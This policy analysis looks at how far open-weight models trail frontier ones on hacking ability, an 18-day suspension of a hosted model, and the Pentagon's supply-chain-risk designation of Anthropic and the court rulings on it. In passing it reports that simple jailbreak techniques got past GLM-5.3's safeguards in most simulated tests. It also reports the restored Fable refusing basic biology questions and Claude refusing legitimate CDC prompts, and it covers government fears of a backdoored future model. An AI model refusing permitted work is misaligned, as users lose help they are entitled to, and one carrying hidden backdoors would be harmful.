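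The gap is usually longer in cybersecurity. In July, AISI measured it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using short hacking tasks and simulated company networks. The research group Epoch AI tracks both kinds of gap in *Open-weight models*. Its latest cybersecurity estimate is in Lee and Barry (2026), *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*.

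| Who measured it | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Overall | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Overall | Average of the best | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

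In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Kimi's weights came out almost five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, so AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same. Neither model completed the hardest network.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results may better indicate how a model handles unfamiliar work.

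To limit the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training text and simulated training tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without these cuts. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another Chinese open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so anyone who wanted greater hacking ability could download that model instead.

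### How long a restriction can help

A restriction on a hosted model can keep an ability scarce only until an open-weight model matches it. If that happens 148 days after the hosted model's release, a restriction that starts on day 3 can help for at most 145 days. Those are roughly the dates for Mythos 5, judging by AISI's simulated networks. The June order lasted 18 days. If it had still been in force in December, it would mainly have kept people from using Anthropic's version of an ability they could get elsewhere.

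How much a restriction can reduce risk depends on the ability. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models suggests that the exploit in Amazon's report was already available elsewhere, so restricting Fable 5 could do little to contain it. While Fable 5 was offline, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found the model on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, at roughly half the cost.

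But GLM-5.2 was much worse at carrying out a whole attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from a simulated 32-step break-in that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got to step 11 on average and Kimi K3 to step 17, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so all the models would probably do worse against a well-run company. In June, then, there was a good open-weight substitute for Fable for finding flaws, but not for running an entire break-in.

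An open-weight model suits a criminal better than a hosted one in some ways. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that private AI agents could help criminals with many parts of their work, from breaking into a network to staying there unnoticed. If a suspension moves a criminal from Claude to a private copy of GLM-5.2, investigators lose logs that might have helped them find the attack.

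Running a private copy still takes money and skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, so even a version compressed to half a byte per parameter needs about 1.5 terabytes of memory, the capacity of 11 Nvidia H200 chips. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would fit on two at the same compression. A criminal gang could afford to rent either set of chips, but a teenager with a laptop would have to find a company willing to host the model.

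Chinese developers and officials can lengthen the lag by holding models back. Z.ai kept GLM-5.3's weights private for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that in October China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find software flaws. If China adopts the rules and applies them to general-purpose models, future substitutes may be weaker, though people will keep the models they have already downloaded.

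Restricting a hosted model might also slow its competitors if they learn by copying it. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* offers a simpler explanation for Z.ai's progress, that the company is very good at building these models and has done it for longer than almost anyone else. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed.

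### What the 18-day suspension did to users

Fable's users had several alternatives. Anthropic's other models remained available, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive. The updated model outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. To keep that level of hacking ability scarce, officials would have had to act against OpenAI too.

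*Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that by the end of June, GLM-5.2 was one of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to more than 400 models. The ranking isn't enough to tell how many people chose GLM-5.2 because Fable was offline, since GLM-5.2 was also new and cheap, and Chinese models were already gaining American customers. Anthropic could answer this better by checking how many of Fable's customers moved to other Anthropic models, stopped using Claude, or came back in July.

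The evidence of lost defensive work is mostly complaints. The R Street Institute quotes a security researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings and thought the questions were ones "normal defenders would ask AI". She said that if the aim was national defence, the order had "scored an own goal against us". She and the security executives who asked the administration to lift the order know the work well, but none of them said how many flaws went unfixed.

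Project Glasswing's partners reported at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, or roughly 1,100 a day. At that rate, if all the partners had stopped work for 18 days, they would have found about 20,000 flaws late. The real delay for these partners was probably much smaller, because the order did not cover the earlier Mythos Preview and they had other tools. But this estimate leaves out people using Fable outside the programme, including volunteers who maintain open-source software.

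Some of the disruption continued after Fable returned. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints that the restored model refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. Anthropic promised to improve the filter.

Defenders can sometimes switch to another model successfully. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's models in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face already knew how to run open-weight models, so its experience is weak evidence of how quickly a hospital could adapt.

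### Foreign plans for an American cut-off

*Fable’s Return and Fallout* and the R Street Institute both say the order encourages other countries to build their own AI. Neither names a government that changed its plans because of the order.

The suspension of Fable may have strengthened governments' plans to develop their own AI, but many of these plans were already under way. In February 2025 the European Commission announced €20 billion for very large AI data centres. That August South Korea chose five teams to build national models, and in September Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a model with open weights and training data. Worries about American cut-offs also predated the order. In 2025 the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative after the United States had sanctioned some of its officials.

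A foreign company can prepare for a cut-off without a national model by keeping a copy of an open-weight model and testing every few months whether its software still works with that model. On Raschka's measure, a company that switched to Kimi K3.1 Pro in December would have lost about three months of progress in general ability, which most office workers would hardly notice. If it insisted on an American model, it would have lost about six months by switching to Amazon's Ergo. Repeated American cut-offs could therefore lead even close allies to keep Chinese models in reserve.

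New budgets or signed contracts that cite the June order would be better evidence of this than speeches about sovereignty. A lasting fall in the American share of AI spending by foreign banks and governments would also be better evidence, if it began in June and price did not explain it.

### Slowing the substitutes by limiting chips

A government can also try to slow the companies that make the substitutes. The United States has a large advantage in computing power, with 72% of the world's AI capacity since 2022 against about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese companies have made up some of the difference by renting chips abroad, which the November rule now restricts.

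The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses its overseas chips entirely. The forecast comes from a company with an interest in how officials and investors see its prospects. Moonshot may not lose all access, because the rule lets Chinese companies rent smaller amounts without a licence.

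A longer wait between releases would make the lag much longer. Suppose Moonshot's next model again starts 64 days behind. If the following model comes six months later, the gap will grow to about eight months before that release narrows it. If it comes a year later, the gap will reach about 14 months. With fewer chips, each new model might also start further behind. But if DeepSeek or Z.ai releases a strong open-weight model in the meantime, that model will narrow the gap before Moonshot's does.

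Studies of earlier chip controls found large leaks. Grunewald and Fist estimated for CNAS in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), Gupta, Walker and Reddie argued that better software had also weakened the controls, because the Chinese company Tencent could power a large model with Nvidia's H20s, which were still legal to export. Constantin noted that the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips.

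On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind the frontier when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. The leading Chinese models have therefore moved closer to the frontier despite four years of export controls. The gap might have closed sooner without the controls, so this doesn't prove that they failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

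### Whether the delay is worth its cost

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is the best example of a restriction giving defenders time. By an early count, Glasswing's partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a head start. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, can also build complete exploits by itself, and in the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but AISI's public tests also indicate that defenders get only a few months.

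Delaying attackers' access to a model by a few months can have lasting value if defenders have it in the meantime, because the programs they repair stay repaired whichever model attackers use later. A restricted access tier can give defenders this advantage, but the June order at first took Mythos 5 away from defenders and attackers alike. The order began to give defenders an advantage only on 26 June, when approved American organisations got the model back.

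Z.ai argues that such tiers leave out too many people. It wants open-source developers and small security teams to have advanced defensive tools too, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Smaller teams protect much of the world's software, but releasing a model's weights also gives the model to every attacker who can run it. Anthropic's free scans of open-source projects help some of the same people with less risk.

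Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and produced working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A burst of fixes for AI-found flaws could therefore give attackers more flaws to exploit if software makers publish the fixes long before they deliver them.

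The number of flaws found is a poor measure of whether a delay was worth it. If defenders fix 60% of the flaws they find, and 70% of the affected computers install each fix before an open-weight model catches up, the delay would remove only 42% of the exposure from those flaws. Real figures for both steps would show how much defenders gain from an extra month, and whether spending money on faster updates would protect more people than a longer restriction.

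Officials would also need to know what attackers did. Investigators could record which model, if any, attackers used in each serious break-in. Researchers could assign the same simulated attack to two groups, one using a restricted model and the other using only its substitutes. For the June suspension, Anthropic and its partners could compare how many flaws they found and fixed each week before, during and after the order. They could publish these weekly totals without identifying any unfixed flaws.

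## Does government purchasing improve oversight or punish disagreement?

A government can influence an AI model as a customer, without restricting anyone's use of it. Federal agencies can ask a provider for tests, records and promises that no law requires, and can buy from another provider if it refuses. Early in 2026, the US Department of War used this leverage to try to remove two limits on military use of Claude. When Anthropic kept the limits, the department declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. One court has struck down the first designation as unlawful retaliation, and another has upheld the second.

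### How a buyer sets rules

A contract can require a provider to report incidents, warn the agency before changing a model, or allow audits. The provider can add its own conditions, usually in a usage policy that lists prohibited uses. Agencies also need security approval before they use a cloud service. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance. In June 2025 Claude also received the highest level of cloud approval for unclassified work.

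The department and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before military users get access to it. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests.

The buyer can also take over much of the control that a provider normally has over a hosted model. Military users get a special version, Claude Gov, and Anthropic can't see their prompts or the risk score the system gives each one. Once a version is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce the limits on military use in its contract.

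A dissatisfied buyer can end the contract or let it run out. Federal rules also let agencies suspend or debar a company, which keeps it from winning new federal contracts. The company normally gets notice and a chance to respond. The government can issue a supply-chain-risk designation without those steps, and the designation can also keep other contractors from using the excluded product in covered work.

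### Federal purchasing rules since 2025

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. One covers how agencies use AI and requires them to test a system and assess its likely effects before relying on it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. The other covers how agencies buy AI, so that providers supply what agencies need for those checks.

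In July 2025, President Trump added an ideological requirement by executive order. Agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, calls for accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers to build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. OMB turned these principles into contract terms in December 2025. A provider that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

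Secretary of War Pete Hegseth went further on 9 January 2026, ordering his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's civilian purchasing, proposed a similar clause.

| Rule | What it asks of a model provider | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| OMB on using AI, April 2025 | Support for the agency's testing and monitoring of high-impact uses | Agencies, except national security systems |
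| OMB on buying AI, April 2025 | No training on non-public government data without consent; terms that make it easier to switch supplier | Agencies, except national security systems |
| OMB on neutrality, December 2025 | A usage policy, a description of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers | Language models, with possible exceptions for national security |
| Hegseth's memo, January 2026 | Permission for any lawful use | Department of War |
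| GSA's draft clause, March 2026 | Permission for any lawful government purpose; no refusals based on the provider's own policies | Civilian purchases through GSA |

The disclosure terms help oversight because an agency that knows how a provider has set up a model is more likely to notice a hidden change. The neutrality test is harder to apply fairly. Two officials could easily disagree about whether an answer on affirmative action is partisan, so an official who disliked a company could probably find a violation.

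Banning providers from refusing government requests would solve a problem. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, and Anthropic worked with the CDC to allow its work. But under a ban, a provider would also have to answer anyone who had stolen a government account.

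These rules mostly concern the government's own use of AI. None of them requires a provider to test whether the public could use its model to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the department's work, and it made similar agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's military usage policy allowed some uses that its commercial policy restricted, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

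The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Amodei wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written for.

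An incident in January worsened the dispute. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

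Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

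At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments that needed to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon and Google to choose between the Pentagon and one of their largest cloud customers.

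OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours. Several civilian agencies, including the Treasury, cut off Claude over the next few days.

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. Anthropic received them on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then issued a memo ordering department offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California court dates that memo to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's account of the appeals court's opinion gives 6 March.

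Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws require challenges in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the first designation on 26 March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's directives, and GSA restored Claude for civilian agencies on 3 April. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second designation, so defence contractors still could not use Claude in covered work for the department. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing in wartime, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

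The exclusion was narrower than the one Hegseth's post threatened. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers conceded contractors could keep using Claude commercially and for other agencies under the first designation. Contractors could even use Claude to write software for a military system, unless the department separately told them not to. But the broader threat had already led more than 100 businesses to contact Anthropic and one partner to switch to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

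### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin struck down the first designation on 27 August. The designation rested on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect military computer systems from tampering. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier if "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously add functions to, or otherwise subvert such a system. Lin held that the law targets covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

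She also found that the department had skipped steps the law requires. Hegseth had to decide that no less intrusive measure would work and tell Congress which ones he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. The department's own rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

The government's reasons also changed during the lawsuit. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic explained that it had no access to models already in military use, and the department produced no evidence that it did. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the department tests every version before using it, and that any software supplier could try the same thing.

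In Lin's view, Anthropic's public criticism set it apart. Michael had written that the company's risk level rose partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning all commercial activity with the company.

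Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling also leaves the department free to lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which rested on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use.

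Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read those last words broadly. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Anthropic could fit the definition whatever its motives, because it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

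The majority accepted that Anthropic might be unable to switch Claude off remotely. But the company shapes each new version through training, and the military cannot keep using an old one forever. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the court also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

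Katsas also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. He found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. He considered any mistake about advance notice harmless because the department sent its evidence on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth turned the company down on 3 June.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 law. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

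| Question | Judge Lin, § 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law targets hostile or covert acts | No, only what the company does |
| Did officials consider milder steps? | No evidence that they did | They could reasonably choose a clean break |
| Was later notice enough? | No, there was no emergency | Yes, the need for speed justified it |
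| Why did officials act? | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The first two rows do not conflict because the laws are worded differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. The last two rows are harder to reconcile because the same Constitution applies to both designations.

Lin's account of the government's reasons seems stronger for the directives of 27 February, which attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" and applied to agencies that had no part in the contract dispute. The exclusion from military systems is less clear-cut. The department had asked for the same term for months, and might well have dropped even a supplier that quietly refused it. But Lin read one of the government's filings as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided these actions by accepting the term, which makes it harder to treat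 the refusal as the whole explanation.

Henderson's reading of the 2018 law is more convincing than the majority's. Cloud companies routinely control what their software does and prohibit some uses of it. If that counts as manipulation, almost any of them could qualify as a supply-chain risk. The secretary would still have to find the exclusion necessary for national security, but judges rarely question such findings.

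Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

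### Reliable suppliers and unsafe uses

A military has to know that its equipment will work when needed. If a naval unit builds its planning around Claude and the next version refuses part of the job, the unit must either keep an ageing model or switch to a competitor's, perhaps in the middle of a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that this uncertainty is a risk even if the supplier doesn't intend sabotage. AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, is a think tank close to Trump.

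The department's best evidence comes from a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company for real-time approval of an exception to one of its limits. Even if they meant this as a helpful compromise, no commander would want to phone a supplier during an attack. There is also a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not Anthropic's chief executive.

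These are good reasons to buy a different model. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the military to another supplier. The department says switching suppliers would not have addressed the use of Claude in other contractors' products. Lin answered that ordinary purchasing rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

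A supplier also needs to be able to refuse uses it thinks unsafe, because a model can be too unreliable for a use that is legal. Suppose an autonomous weapon classifies vehicles correctly 99% of the time and scans 10,000 of them, of which 100 are hostile. It would flag 99 of the hostile vehicles and 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones, so half its targets would be civilian. The supplier may know about such failures before the buyer does, but a contract that permits every lawful use gives it no way to refuse the uses where they would occur.

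Officials can lawfully buy many kinds of commercial data about Americans, such as location records, but they have never had enough analysts to study everybody's. A capable model could analyze it all. Congress could decide whether to allow that, and its decision would bind every supplier. Until Congress decides, a company's surveillance limit restricts only the use of its own model, and only if the military respects the contract.

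Both sides could have protected their main interests with a narrower agreement. Anthropic could have promised to keep a tested version available for a fixed period and to disclose new refusals before each upgrade. The department could have accepted the two limits on Claude and used other models for the work those limits ruled out. Such a contract would have cost more to manage, but the department already had agreements with three other large AI companies.

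### Purchasing as safety oversight

Until the dispute, purchasing gave the department a lot of useful oversight. The department could investigate Anthropic's security, test each model on realistic tasks and decide when to install a new one. No US regulator has equivalent powers over models the public uses.

But good tests do not help if officials ignore them. In his memo, Michael raised fears of hidden biases and backdoors, but the record contains no explanation of why the department's own testing could not detect them. Other parts of the government apparently did not share his fears. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos in April, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

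The buyer's interests can also differ from the public's. A regulator would normally ask a company for stronger safeguards, but the department used its leverage to get fewer restrictions. The CDC also wanted fewer refusals, for a good medical reason. An agency will mostly bargain for what helps its own work, so purchasing is a poor way to protect people outside the negotiation.

Most of the pressure on Anthropic came from the label rather than the lost contract. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the government's actions, if they took full effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions", at least 20 times that yearly average. Anthropic was seeking a court order when it made this estimate, but the enquiries from customers suggest the fear was real.

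Like the June suspension, a penalty that large may also make other companies less candid. The company that replaces Anthropic may know its model is unreliable for some military task but decide that a public warning is too risky. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the government's actions threatened open debate about the technology's dangers.

Agencies could use purchasing more fairly by publishing their terms before companies bid and applying them to every bidder. Someone outside the negotiations should assess the supplier's risk, as the department's rules already required. Agencies could also make some voluntary safety promises binding, for example by buying frontier models only from companies whose outside auditor has finished an audit. The White House accord sets no deadline for such audits. These purchasing conditions would not affect companies that do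 not sell to the government.

### Exclusion in Britain

The British government can also exclude a supplier on national security grounds, but the supplier can go to court first. Before putting a company on a debarment list under the Procurement Act 2023, a minister must notify the company and wait eight working days, during which it can ask a court to suspend the decision. The company also has 30 days to appeal.

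Under that procedure, Anthropic would have received a formal notice before the exclusion took effect and could have asked for a hearing within days. The delay would have done the US military little harm, because the department gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude and Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. If Claude was safe enough to use during that time, officials could have waited eight working days for the company's reply.

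The British law has weaknesses too. It does not define what counts as a threat to national security, so a minister could try to use it against a company that refused a contract term. Appeals are limited to legal mistakes, and British judges tend to defer to ministers on security.

Britain separates safety testing from purchasing more clearly. AISI does not negotiate military contracts, so a company can show it a weakness without giving evidence to the official negotiating its contract. But AISI and that official work for the same government, so if a minister punished a company for its public warnings, the company might stop cooperating with AISI too.
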